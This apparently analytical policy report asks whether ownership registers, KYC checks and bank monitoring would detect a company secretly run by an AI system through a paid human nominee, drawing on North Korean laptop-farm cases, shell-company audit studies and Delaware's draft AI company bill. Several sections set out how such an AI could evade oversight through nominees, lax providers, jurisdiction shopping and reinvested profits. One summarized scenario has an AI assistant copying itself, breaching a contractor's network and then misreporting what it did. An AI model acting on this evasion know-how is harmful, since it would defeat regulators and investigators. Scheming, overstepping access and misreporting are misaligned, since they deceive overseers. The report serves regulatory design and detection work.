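The closest human parallel is probably a North Korean scheme to place IT workers in remote jobs at American companies. The workers, many of them in China or Russia, apply under stolen or purchased American identities. The employer ships a laptop to what it believes is the new employee's home. A paid helper there keeps the laptop running and installs software that lets the worker use it from abroad. Prosecutors call a home full of these laptops a "laptop farm". One helper, Christina Chapman, charged the North Koreans $176,850, according to Fortune (2025).

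The scheme mainly tested employers' hiring checks, but some helpers also used companies. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (April 2026) describes how Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, two New Jersey men, set up shell companies to make the workers appear to belong to legitimate American businesses. The companies had no employees or operations, but their accounts received millions of dollars from the deceived employers, much of which went overseas. Both men were real US residents, so either would presumably have passed an identity check.

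Erick Prince used his own company, Taggcar, to supply employers with supposedly "certified" workers, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* (May 2026). That announcement also covers Matthew Knoot, who ran a laptop farm in Nashville. In October the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against another group, which include two arrested Americans. The schemes lasted between about one and six years:

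| US helpers | Period | Employers affected | Controllers or workers overseas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knoot | July 2022 to August 2023 | At least 4 | A worker in China, whose name the announcement does not give |
| Kejia Wang, Zhenxing Wang and others | About 2021 to October 2024 | More than 100 | Eight other defendants still at large in April 2026 |
| Prince and others | June 2020 to August 2024 | More than 64 | Two North Korean defendants, both fugitives |
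| Michael Bostelle and Juan Pena (allegedly) | 2019 to about July 2025 | More than 70 | Ten named defendants based in China |

This list shows that a scheme with many helpers and dozens of deceived companies can last for years. It cannot show how long a typical scheme lasts, because it leaves out those that nobody has found.

The announcements are clearer about how the investigations ended than about how they began. The FBI searched Knoot's home in August 2023. In October 2024, agents searched eight locations in the Wang case and recovered more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices. In September 2026, they took action at more than 40 homes in Texas, which yielded about 187 devices. Investigators also identified a network of fraudulent email accounts. According to the October announcement, CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity firm, monitors its customers' networks for these workers and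 collaborated with the FBI. None of the three announcements credits an ownership register or a bank's identity check.

The helpers' cases also offer little support for the idea of quick confessions. After the search of his home, Knoot made false statements and destroyed evidence, although the North Koreans had paid him only $15,100. Kejia Wang pleaded guilty in September 2025, about eleven months after the searches in his case, and Zhenxing Wang pleaded guilty in January 2026. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who sold stolen American identities to the workers, also pleaded guilty, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme That Generated Income for North*. These helpers eventually admitted guilt, but a plea months into a case is not the early cooperation that the investigators in *The Puppet Masters* had in mind.

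Kejia Wang knew whom he was dealing with. He traveled to China twice in 2023 to meet people involved in the scheme, including a former classmate he knew to be North Korean. Other helpers may not have known. According to an FBI notice summarized in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* (Greig, 2026), the workers typically claim to be East Asians who need a temporary presence in the United States, or Eastern Europeans displaced by the war in Ukraine. A helper who believed this could confess honestly and still send investigators after the wrong person. If an AI system told Ella the same story, investigators might spend months looking for a refugee who did not exist.

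The workers have also adapted to stricter hiring checks. According to Greig, they now pay Americans to appear on camera, attend interviews and provide fingerprints or urine samples. The checks have not ended the scheme, but whenever one requires a human body, the controller must involve another person who might talk. An AI system would have the same problem, probably more often, because it could never appear in person. The North Koreans have sometimes responded to trouble by threatening violence, and have hired people in the United States to intimidate laptop farm operators at home, which creates more potential witnesses.

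### The same clues with an AI in charge

No source has examined how many of these clues would remain if an AI system took the North Koreans' place, so the answer has to be inferred. The laptops were in the helpers' homes because employers ship equipment to employees. An AI system running its own company has no employer to deceive, so that clue would mostly disappear. CrowdStrike likewise needs a customer's network to monitor. Both clues could return if the AI-controlled company sold remote work to other businesses.

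A person whose identity has been stolen might notice records of income that he never earned. In Knoot's case, federal tax and Social Security records listed most or all of the workers' pay under the name of Andrew M., an American whose identity the group had stolen. An AI-controlled company that used stolen identities would run the same risk of exposure, but one that hired Ella would not, because she lends her own name willingly.

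The helpers, their messages and their payments would remain as evidence. In the North Korean cases, evidence of this kind led to named people. Greig (2026), in *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*, reports that the Treasury sanctioned two Russians accused of laundering the money, along with several North Koreans. One of them, Kim Ki Hyok, leads a delegation of workers in Russia, checks that they meet their earnings targets and has sent at least $500,000 home. A scheme run by humans needs supervisors and eventually sends money to somebody who wants to spend it, but an AI system might need no supervisors and could leave its profits in the company. The evidence would then not necessarily lead to a person, though it might lead to whoever had set up the system or paid for it.

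The authorities can disrupt a scheme without catching the people in charge. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced the seizure of 29 financial accounts, 21 websites and about 200 computers, but the eight remaining defendants in the Wang case were still free the following spring. Controllers who stay free can start again. Researchers expect the disruption from the Texas raids to be short-lived, according to iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers*. LoPucki thinks companies run by algorithms would be worse in this respect, since they are "harder to catch and impossible to punish". An AI system that lost both Ella and Larkfield's bank account might advertise for another student.

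## The case that the checks would stop at the named human

Questioning Ella could tell investigators a lot, but they would first need a reason to question her, and ownership checks might never give them one. The bank has to find a human being behind Larkfield, and Ella meets that requirement once she sends in her passport.

### A search that has to end with a human

Ownership rules are based on the assumption that every company has a human controller. LoPucki points out that FATF's definition does not account for companies controlled by algorithms. The reasoning, which he quotes from *The Puppet Masters*, is that one company may own another, but a natural person always controls the company at the end of the chain. A bank clerk who has found only companies therefore knows to keep looking, but will probably think the search is finished after finding Ella.

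If an AI system controls the company, the bank may accept a plausible person as the owner who does not make the decisions, or name a senior manager because it found no owner. In either case, the bank cannot tell from its file that no human is in charge. The EU's requirement to record that no owner was found will help only a little, because an ordinary company with dozens of small shareholders will produce the same record.

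A bank can make the same mistake about a human criminal. If Ella is fronting for a fraudster called Marc, the bank accepts her just as readily. But its staff know that people like Marc exist and have some idea how to spot them, for example when one phones about a payment that only the owner should know about. Presumably few banks train their staff to consider that an AI system might be behind Ella instead.

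This argument is limited by banks' duty to follow up on warning signs. A careful bank might think it odd that a student owns a busy kitchen equipment business and ask her more questions. How much this helps depends on whether banks and corporate service providers react to warning signs in practice, which researchers have tested several times.

### Shopping for anonymous companies

LoPucki recounts an early test by the political scientist J. C. Sharman, who emailed 54 corporate service providers in 22 countries. Sharman asked for a company and a bank account for an invented consulting business, without offering certified proof of his identity. Of the 45 providers that sent valid replies, 28 insisted on notarized or certified documents. The other 17 wanted only a credit card and a delivery address to set up the company, but only five of them would also arrange a bank account without notarized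 identification.

Sharman went ahead with two of the offers. One was for a Nevada corporation with a nominee director and nominee shareholders, and the corporation's formation papers did not mention him. It obtained an online account at one of the five largest US banks, which accepted a scan of his driver's license showing an old address. The bank had his real name, so the account was not fully anonymous.

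In a much larger experiment, described in *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as 21 fictitious consultants and wrote to 3,773 providers, asking what a company would cost and what documents they would have to supply. The original report counts 7,466 requests in 182 countries, while LoPucki counts 7,462 in 181. Providers did not ask for proper identification in 48% of their replies, and did not ask for any in 22%.

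These are shares of the replies. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up paper, breaks down a slightly lower total of 7,146 emails. About 61% got no reply. Of the 2,781 replies, 616 offered a company without asking for any identification, which is the 22%. Roughly another 26% accepted an uncertified copy of a passport or similar document. The rest refused the business or asked for certified documents.

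The researchers also chose at random which version of the email each provider received. Some received the placebo, a plain request from a low-risk customer, and others received a version with an added feature. This random assignment let the researchers attribute differences in the replies to the added feature.

Some emails came from a consultant in a country known for corruption who claimed to work in government procurement. Providers answered him less often, but those who answered were less likely to demand certified identification. Customers with a possible link to terrorism got fewer replies and fewer offers of an anonymous company, though providers asked them for documents less often too. Telling providers about the international rules made no difference, even when the email mentioned penalties, but demands for certified documents fell sharply when the customer offered to pay extra for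 breaking the rules. These results suggest that ignorance of the rules was not the main problem.

Providers' location mattered more than risk, and offshore providers were unexpectedly the stricter ones. Findley, Gullo and colleagues calculate that, to get one offer without identification, a customer would have to approach an average of more than 25 providers in offshore centers but only about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Findley and colleagues report that in several countries that regulate these providers, nearly all of them asked for documents. One provider wrote to the researchers that "no information is taken, so none can be given." Where providers keep no records, even a court order achieves little.

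### A second round ten years later

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails. Each figure in this table is a share of all emails sent, and the published percentages do not add up to exactly 100.

| Provider's response | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused the business | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Asked for certified identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
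| Accepted an uncertified copy | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Asked for no identification | 8.7% | 10.0% |

A decade of new rules had produced no visible improvement. A customer now needed about 10 approaches instead of 11 to get an offer without identification. Findley and colleagues warn against reading much into this small change, because the two groups of providers differed. The second search was more thorough, and some firms had closed since the first, including Mossack Fonseca, the law firm whose leaked files became known as the Panama Papers.

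One possible reason is that the main reform of those years was the introduction of public ownership registers, which accepted entries without proof. The British register listed a Mr Jesus Christ whose country of residence was "Heaven". Britain's new identity checks should remove entries like that one, but not Ella's.

Stricter law seems to help somewhat. Findley and colleagues compared the 2010–11 results with a database of financial regulation in 61 countries and territories, and found that providers generally complied more where the written rules were stricter. But the rules accounted for only about 17% of the variation between places. FATF's executive secretary, David Lewis, said in 2019 that banks' preventive measures had "a 100% failure rate" and often became a box-ticking exercise.

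### Testing the banks

A lax provider would matter less if banks caught what it missed. Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested this in *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021) with about 5,000 banks, including the head office of every bank listed by SWIFT, the messaging network for international transfers. This time the researchers used real companies, which they had formed in places with different reputations. Research assistants wrote truthfully on the companies' behalf to ask about opening an account. Each bank got three inquiries, at least three months apart.

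Companies from Australia and New Zealand were the low-risk comparison. Others came from the United States, Britain, two offshore centers, Bangladesh and Papua New Guinea (for corruption risk), and Pakistan (for terrorism risk). Some emails mentioned the rules or the penalties for breaking them, and some stated that the owner insisted on secrecy. Each company's stated turnover was $500,000, $3 million or $30 million.

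Before running the experiment, the researchers asked 116 scholars of international political economy to predict the results. They expected banks to react strongly to risk, but most of the variations made little difference. Banks did ignore and refuse more inquiries when the customer demanded secrecy or the company was Pakistani. Even then, they seemed either to accept or reject the customer, although the rules call for closer checks on risky ones. Banks asked for the owner's identification less often when the company came from one of the two offshore centers, which is the opposite of what the rules intend. Turnover had no significant effect, so greed does not explain the results well either.

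In the summary of the published version of *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman suggest that banks follow habits and standard procedures. If so, a bank would probably not detect an AI-controlled company with ordinary paperwork. Staff who do not react to warning signs in regulators' manuals are unlikely to react to a sign that no manual mentions, although nobody has tested this.

The bank experiment has two weaknesses. Only 22.7% of the 15,563 emails got a reply, and some banks may have stayed silent out of caution. The researchers think most of the silence had other causes, because about three-quarters of the banks had also ignored an innocuous test message. The experiment also measured only how banks answered an inquiry, and a bank that gave a casual answer might still have asked harder questions before opening the account.

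The most important finding for Larkfield is that about a third of the replies that asked for identity documents did not specify that they had to belong to the company's actual owner. These replies stated or implied that the representative's documents would do. Findley and colleagues conclude that even the most searching identity check is "for naught" if the bank applies it to a nominee. They suggest that banks neglect the harder question of who owns or controls the company because people can do so in many different ways, whereas collecting a passport copy is easy to turn into a routine.

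### What carries over to an AI system

These experiments tested whether a customer could get a company or an account without proper identification. Larkfield would not need to avoid identification, because Ella could satisfy even a provider that followed every identification rule. The 22% figure therefore does not measure how often an AI system with a willing nominee would succeed, and such a system would presumably succeed more often.

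The results are more directly relevant to an AI system that has no nominee. The 21 consultants in *Global Shell Games* did not exist. Providers saw only a name and a series of emails, and hundreds were willing to form companies for them. An AI system can write such emails too. Where providers ask for no documents, it might obtain a company without involving any human who knew enough to expose it.

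Stricter checks would close off that route and force the AI system to rely on nominees, with the risks they bring. An identity check cannot detect an AI system, but it might still help investigators a good deal because it leaves them with a witness. They would benefit only if somebody later opens an investigation.

Checks that accept professional nominees add much less risk for the controller, because one nominee may serve hundreds of companies. On balance, the experiments support the sceptics' view that a check would not reveal the controller, but they do not show how many humans an AI system would have to trust.

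### Moving to a less demanding country

Companies could also avoid a country's tighter checks by registering elsewhere. The law of the place where a company is registered generally decides what it must disclose about its owners, even if it does all its business in another place. LoPucki gives the example of a Delaware corporation that operates only in California. Californian law would govern its shareholder meetings and the election of its directors, which hardly matter if the directors are nominees, but Delaware law would still govern what it had to disclose about its owners. The European Court of Justice reached a similar result in 1999, when it held that a company formed in Britain could carry on its entire business in Denmark.

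Companies can also move to another jurisdiction after they are formed, often without moving staff or property. LoPucki surveyed eight jurisdictions outside the United States and found that all but China and Japan allowed companies to move both in and out by at least one method. He concludes that rules against algorithmic control could not work until nearly every jurisdiction adopted them. Governments that earn fees from forming companies have a reason not to adopt them, because many of their customers are paying for secrecy. LoPucki also thinks stricter duties on corporate service providers would make little difference, since founders can deal with the registry themselves.

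Knobel goes further in *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), published in ACAMS Today, a magazine for anti-money-laundering specialists. He imagines that secrecy jurisdictions in need of cash might let AI agents form companies directly. He adds that companies without humans may already exist, since few countries have public ownership registers and nobody may be checking. This is speculation, which he acknowledges by calling the article exploratory.

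The history of offshore centers is some evidence against LoPucki's pessimism. Under pressure from larger countries, these centers tightened their laws so much that by 2015 most had stricter rules on paper than most onshore countries. Their providers had also complied better in the 2010–11 experiment. Findley, Gullo and colleagues argue that FATF disproved the view, common in the 1990s, that countries would compete by weakening their rules.

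But this kind of pressure works best on small jurisdictions. The United States stood out in the same comparison because its providers complied much less than its written rules would suggest. Of the 660 American replies in the first experiment, 274 offered a company without identification. A foreign bank would lose little business by turning away every company from a small island, but it could hardly turn away every company from Delaware. If the least demanding jurisdiction is a large economy, other countries have few ways to isolate it.

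Governments have some power over companies formed elsewhere. LoPucki accepts that they can seize any assets within their borders and make disclosure a condition of doing business there. An American state can exclude these companies, as long as it does not interfere with interstate commerce. In practice, states usually ask only that the company identify itself, appoint a local agent to receive legal papers and pay a fee. Banks could refuse companies from places that collect no ownership information, but the bank experiment suggests that few do unless the place has an especially bad reputation.

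### Penalties and frozen accounts

Ownership filings depend heavily on deterrence. When a registrar does not check who controls a company, it relies on the people filing to tell the truth, partly because they could be punished for lying. Knobel argues that neither the likelihood of getting caught nor the harshness of the penalty would deter an autonomous AI agent, because "there is no 'jail' for AI." Such an agent could also create hundreds of companies, all with limited liability. Courts can sometimes make directors or owners pay a company's debts if they acted illegally, but in this case a court might find nobody to pursue.

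Knobel is surely right about prison, but he may go too far in dismissing the chance of getting caught. An AI system trying to make money has a reason to avoid losing it, whether or not it fears anything. If it expected to lose Larkfield's account over a false filing, it might decide not to lie. This is an inference about how such a system would plan, and it is weaker for a system that has hundreds of companies and could keep operating after losing a few.

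Penalties can still deter the humans whom the AI system needs. Ella might refuse the job if she knew that signing a false ownership statement could put her in prison, and a licensed provider could lose its business. Knobel points out that an AI system which hires a nominee has at least one human involved, if only nominally. The threat works less well on people who do not understand what they are signing, so a controller has a strong reason to recruit them.

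A court order freezing Larkfield's account binds the bank, so it would work equally well whether the company's instructions came from Ella, from Marc or from an AI system. It would work even if nobody feared punishment or knew who was in control. The company could then no longer pay its suppliers or Ella. But a prosecutor would still need a reason to single out Larkfield's account, and the ownership records would show only a student with a valid passport.

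## The case for bringing AI-run companies into the open

Company registration forms have no box for declaring that an AI system runs the company. Several writers, and officials in one US state, think the law should allow disclosed AI control, meaning AI control that a company declares to the register, its bank or the firms it trades with. They would also require a human or a company to be responsible for the AI. They disagree about who should be responsible and how much the owner should have to pay if the AI causes harm.

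### At least one accountable human

In ACAMS Today, Knobel proposes requiring every company to have at least one human who is liable for what it does. He would keep this rule until governments can make AI agents obey the law, or at least deter them. The human would prove their identity in person, for example at a police station or a bank. Countries could also require that person to live there, or require a licensed professional to confirm that a human is present, because professionals have something to lose.

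Knobel would repeat the check whenever a company changes owners. Otherwise an AI system could buy a shelf company whose founder had appeared in person years earlier. He would also suspend remote formation until people can tell real video from fake. That would be a large change in Europe. EU law requires member states to offer online formation for at least private limited companies, and founders in Estonia can finish in under two hours. In his earlier article for the Tax Justice Network, Knobel considered a milder check, like the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, but he thought AI might eventually solve those too.

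An in-person check would stop the simplest deception, naming a person who does not exist. The invented consultants who got offers from hundreds of providers by email could not have visited a police station. Ella could, and Knobel accepts that an AI system might hire somebody like her. But his rule would make her liable for Larkfield's conduct even if no other human had any part in it. Her $300 a month is poor pay for that risk, which whoever recruited her might not have mentioned. Victims might not recover much from her either, since a student has little money.

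### Companies that AI systems run and humans own

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) start from a different problem: it may be hard to tell which AI caused a harm. They imagine a household in 2030 whose AI assistant offers to speed up the internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the household has been using a defense contractor's network. By then the open-source agents no longer exist, and the main systems claim that they stayed within their instructions.

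Arbel and colleagues want the law to establish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity, which they compare to know-your-customer (KYC) checks, ties every action by an AI to the human on whose behalf it acts. "Thick" identity separates one AI actor from another, so that a penalty falls on the one that caused the harm.

They propose to achieve both with an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Like any company, it could own property, make contracts and face lawsuits. AI systems would run it, but its owners would have to be identifiable humans. Each A-corp would have a unique digital certificate, and the law would treat an action as the company's only if the action carried that certificate. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could grant narrower permissions to other AI systems, perhaps to place orders but not to borrow money. Investigators could trace any certified action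 to the owners, who might be responsible for any harm they could reasonably have prevented.

The argument for thick identity is more speculative. Whatever its goals, an AI system needs money and computing power to pursue them, and the A-corp would hold both. A manager that shared control with an AI that had different goals might lose these resources, so it would have a strong incentive to choose its subordinates carefully and audit them. A-corps that did this badly would run out of money. Those that survived would behave like single agents with stable goals and take precautions to avoid paying damages.

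This partly answers Knobel's point that there is no jail for AI, because a court could still take away the money that an A-corp's manager needs. The theory has had no real test, though, and the selection it describes could be slow. An A-corp might go bankrupt only after a disaster has harmed people.

### What an agent's credential proves

Proposed know-your-agent checks apply a similar idea to a single piece of software. They tie an agent to an identified principal, a scope of authority and a way to revoke that authority. Suppose Larkfield's purchasing agent orders frying pans from a wholesaler. It presents a credential, which is a digitally signed statement that it acts for Larkfield and may spend up to $5,000 per order until the end of June. The wholesaler's software would typically check three things:

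1. that the signature belongs to an issuer the wholesaler trusts
2. that the agent holds the secret key that matches the credential
3. that the issuer has not withdrawn the credential

If all three checks succeed, the wholesaler knows that somebody has vouched for the agent and that the order is within the agent's limits. How useful this is depends on who issued the credential, which might be Larkfield itself, a payment company or a government registry, and on how the issuer identified Larkfield. If the issuer relied on the bank's ownership file, the credential leads to Ella.

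The scheme assumes that authority passes from the principal to the software. If an AI system secretly controlled the company, the records would show Ella authorizing the agent, but the AI system would be telling her what to authorize. The wholesaler's checks would still succeed. As the named principal, though, Ella could presumably revoke the credential and stop the company's purchases, and an AI system that hired her would have to accept that risk.

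Arbel and colleagues think that approaches of this kind, such as the IDs for AI systems that Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024, could solve the problem of thin identity but not of thick identity. Thin identity is more relevant to ownership checks because banks and registrars are looking for a human, but it helps them only if the human principal is more than a front.

### Delaware's draft bill

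The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (June 2, 2026) would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which an AI agent would openly manage. The draft defines an AI agent as software that makes autonomous decisions "without routine human supervision or intervention".

At first AICs would exist only in a regulatory sandbox, a trial in which the state waives selected rules for the participants. The sandbox would last 30 months, and each test could last up to 24. A committee with ten voting members, including the attorney general and the chief justice, would choose the participants. Applicants would have to describe the risks, list the rules they want waived and swear that they can shut the AI agent down. The secretary of state could suspend a test immediately on several grounds, including reasonable suspicion of a crime.

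Each AIC would have a single owner, called its member. The chapter on AICs allows the member to be an individual or a Delaware company, but the sandbox chapter, which takes precedence, allows only entities, a term it defines to exclude individuals. During the trial, Anna would therefore have to form an ordinary Delaware company to own an AIC for her. An AIC that lost its member would have to dissolve, so Bayern's company without members could not continue as an AIC.

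The member would have to keep the AIC "adequately capitalized", and creditors could enforce this duty. Among other conditions, the AIC's assets must exceed its liabilities plus a minimum amount set by the secretary of state, and its cash must at least equal that minimum. If the minimum were $100,000, an AIC with $250,000 of liabilities would need more than $350,000 of assets. One with $400,000 of assets but only $60,000 in cash would fail the cash requirement, and its member would have to put in another $40,000.

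The draft would produce a much fuller record than an ordinary company keeps. The AI manager must document every action in a signed record. The member must keep all business records of the test for at least two years after it ends. These are defined to include everything the AI agent receives as input or creates as output. State officials could inspect the records on request. If Larkfield were an AIC, officials could find out why it changed wholesalers in March without asking Ella.

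Before dealing with another business, the AIC must disclose who its member is, its registration number, the test's end date and where to complain. It must also explain that its owner has some protection from liability and that Delaware does not endorse the product. The company's name must include "Artificial Intelligence Company" or an abbreviation. Read literally, the draft allows an AIC to test its product only with other entities, so Larkfield could sell frying pans to restaurant companies but not to households. AICs could pursue any lawful purpose except banking.

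The AIC alone would normally be responsible for its debts. An ordinary limited liability company already protects its owner in this way, but the draft also blocks claims that the AIC was merely the member's instrument or agent, provided the AIC was adequately capitalized when the harm occurred. The member loses this protection by using the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law, or by allowing business that the member knew or should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. The draft also presumes that an AI agent intended its own acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences, which would help anyone suing an AIC because it might otherwise be hard to show that software had intent.

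### The owner behind the member

An AIC's member would be a company, but the draft does not require an applicant to name its human owners. It requires the name of a contact person and the legal history of the applicant's "key personnel", a term it does not define. The member must also give the AIC's registered agent, the local business that receives its legal papers, the name of an individual who can act for it. All of these people could be employees, lawyers or nominees.

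| Information | Who would receive it |
|---|---|
| Name of the member, usually another company | The public, and businesses dealing with the AIC |
| Statement that an AI agent manages the AIC | The public, in the certificate of formation |
| Name of the contact person | The state, in confidence |
| Criminal and regulatory history of key personnel | The state, in confidence |
| Name of the member's representative | The registered agent |
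| The AI agent's inputs and outputs | The state, if it asks |
| Names of the humans who own the member | Nobody, unless the state asks |

The committee could fill this gap, because it may ask applicants for any other information it considers necessary. With only a few applicants, it might well ask who owns them. But the public would not see the answer, because the draft exempts application records from Delaware's public-records law. Officials could share the records with other government agencies, including foreign regulators, and with grand juries. The certificate of formation would be public, but it may contain only the items on a fixed list. Human owners are not on that list, so an AIC could not add Anna's name even if she wanted it there.

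An ordinary company that takes its instructions from an AI system could in theory become the member of an AIC. The draft prohibits one AIC from owning another, but it does not exclude such a company. The register would then openly record the AI manager but still not lead to a human who made decisions. This is an inference from the draft's wording, and a careful committee would probably reject the applicant if it understood the arrangement.

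An AIC's bank might close part of the gap. The current US rule for company customers would presumably apply to AICs, so a bank would have to ask for the main owners behind the member. It would also have to ask for a human manager, but an AIC's manager is software by definition, so someone would have to choose a person to put on the form. The draft does not mention this problem.

### The dispute over the liability shield

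In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue for the plan on the grounds that a legal identity gives courts something to hold responsible and makes an AI agent's conduct "visible, traceable and accountable", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents*. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state, and John Nay is the chief executive of Norm Ai and wrote the earlier *Science* article with Gervais.

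Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee behind the proposal, argues that AI agents already make transactions and that nobody is clearly accountable when these go wrong. He gave the example of Morgan Stanley letting AI agents use its stock trading platforms, according to Spotlight Delaware, a local news outlet. Delaware also has a financial motive. Companies registered there provide more than $2 billion a year in taxes and fees, about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez said that a new type of company would be a "huge benefit".

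Critics have focused on the liability shield. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, considers it too generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). On a corporate law blog, Jenkins (2026) asks why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet" from liability. Jenkins also reports that Ann Lipton, another commentator, doubts the shield would work as intended. The draft partly supports that doubt, because it leaves members liable under other laws for their own conduct. For example, a court might hold a member responsible for carelessly choosing an unsafe AI agent.

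John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the bill's main drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that the shield is the incentive for companies to take part. The criticism is therefore hard to satisfy, because a weaker shield would give owners less reason to accept the record-keeping, capital requirements and inspections. Strengthening the shield would encourage disclosure, but victims would bear more of the losses. Knobel would instead consider making the people who benefit from an AI-controlled company liable for the harm it causes.

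On October 26, 2026, James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer to request documents about the plan. He asked for details of safety assessments and industry involvement, according to TechSpot, and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. The headline of the committee's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, includes the phrases "Potential for Harm" and "Lack of Transparency". Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

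Comer will soon lose control of the inquiry to the committee's incoming chair, Robert Garcia, a Democrat who may have other priorities (Sprunt, 2026, *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records*). In Delaware, State Representative Cyndie Romer told Spotlight Delaware in June that legislators would not consider the bill until 2027. The bill was still a proposal on November 19, when Quinn said it raised "a big transparency question". To pass, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house. If it became law in June 2027, the sandbox would open by December and close by mid-2030.

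### Companies that would not register

All these schemes share an obvious weakness. An AI system trying to stay hidden would not register, and neither would a human who used one for fraud. Larkfield can already sign contracts and hold a bank account with Ella as its owner, so its controller would gain little from an A-corp certificate or an AIC registration number. Registering would attract attention and create a record of everything the AI did.

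Arbel and colleagues themselves argue that voluntary adoption won't be enough, and they consider legal mandates. Delaware's draft has no such mandate. It would penalize people who break the sandbox's rules, but it wouldn't make it an offense to run an ordinary company through an AI system without declaring it. A company that stayed outside the scheme would be no worse off than it is now.

The best reply is that giving AI-run companies a lawful route would make it reasonable to prohibit hiding AI control. It would be harsh to punish a founder for failing to declare AI control when no form has a place for it. Once a form does, lawmakers could make it an offense to leave the declaration out. This would matter most for a lawful owner such as Anna, who can currently follow an AI's advice on everything without having to declare it. Under the new duty, she would have to declare the AI's control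 or lie about it.

The duty would need a clear boundary, though. Delaware's phrase "without routine human supervision" would cover an AI system that runs Larkfield while Anna is on holiday for a year, but it might not cover one whose recommendations she approves every morning without reading them. A narrow definition would let Anna avoid the duty by clicking a button once a day, while a broad one would include thousands of ordinary businesses that let software set prices or reorder stock.

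Supporters could also argue that declared companies would make undeclared ones stand out. An invented example shows how much this might help. Suppose a country has a million companies, of which 10,000 are AI-controlled, and 100 of the AI-controlled ones are run for crime. Investigators have a test that flags 90% of AI-controlled companies and mistakenly flags 1% of the others. Suppose also that 9,500 of the honest AI-controlled companies register, so investigators no longer need to test them.

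| | Before registration | After registration |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared AI-controlled companies | 10,000 | 500 |
| Of these, flagged by the test | 9,000 | 450 |
| Human-run companies flagged by mistake | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Criminal AI-controlled companies among all those flagged | 90 of 18,900 (1 in 210) | 90 of 10,350 (1 in 115) |

Registration nearly doubles the chance that a flagged company is one of the criminal ones, but that chance remains below 1%. Most false flags fall on human-run companies, and registration does not change how many of these there are. The kind of company being looked for also makes up a smaller share of all companies than before. The share of flagged companies that are AI-controlled falls from almost half to about 4%. Investigators might start to assume that every flag is a false alarm.

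The new offense would still be useful once an investigator had confirmed a case, because prosecutors could charge whoever had hidden the AI's role without first proving fraud, much as they can charge someone for running a business without a license. But they would need evidence that an AI system was in control. In the example, that evidence came from a hypothetical test, which ownership registers and identity checks don't have. A disclosure law would therefore depend on other evidence, such as account activity, computing records or a nominee's testimony.

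### When nobody takes the profits

Knobel's benefit test would count anyone who gains from a company as an owner, so it has the advantage of not depending on anyone declaring that an AI controls the company. He suggests that registers may need to collect information about assets, bank accounts, dividends and other payments, as well as a passport, to find these people. He assumes that people who set up AI-controlled companies will want to make money from them, which is probably true of most people who would set one up today.

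The test works less well if the company reinvests its profits. Suppose an AI system runs Larkfield with no human behind it, and spends the whole annual profit of $200,000 on new stock, advertising and computing. Ella is the only human who clearly gains. Her $3,600 a year equals 1.8% of the profit, so nobody would meet a 25% threshold. Knobel's own wording covers anyone who benefits "in some way", which would include Ella but perhaps also Larkfield's suppliers and staff.

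A test based on the right to receive dividends, as in Colombia, would avoid part of this problem because it doesn't require an actual payment. It would identify Anna if she owned Larkfield and left every dollar in the business, but the ordinary ownership test would already have found her. If two companies owned each other, the right to dividends would belong to a company. The same would be true of a Delaware AIC, whose member is entitled to the profits but would have to be a company during the trial.

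Under the theory behind the A-corp, this could become common. If AI managers want resources for their own goals, they will prefer to keep profits in the company rather than pay them out. Delaware's draft lets either the AI agent or the member decide on a distribution, so an AI manager could reinvest for years if the member did not object. The benefit test would then be least informative for companies with the most independent AI systems.

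A company that never pays out its profits could look suspicious, but many growing businesses run by humans also reinvest everything for years. The payment records that Knobel wants to collect might be more useful for showing how a company spends its money. If Larkfield spent far more on computing than a seller of frying pans should need, an investigator would have a reason to ask what the computing was for.

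## Whether bank monitoring would notice

Larkfield's bank can already see how the company spends its money, because the payments pass through its account. Transaction monitoring continues for as long as the account is open, so it has more chances than an identity check to detect something odd. But lawmakers designed it to find traces of crime, and an AI-controlled company that buys frying pans and sells them honestly may leave none.

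### From an alert to a report

An alert can start with a branch clerk who finds a customer's explanation strange, a police inquiry about an account, or software that scans payments. *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021) describes how this software works, based on 63 interviews with compliance staff, police, regulators and other specialists. Most of it applies rules that compare payments with patterns banks associate with crime, while some compares a customer's behavior with that customer's past behavior or with that of similar customers. A rule might look for sudden heavy use of cash, activity in a dormant account, or money that passes through several accounts and returns to where it started. One bank described in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) put its payments through 70 to 100 rules.

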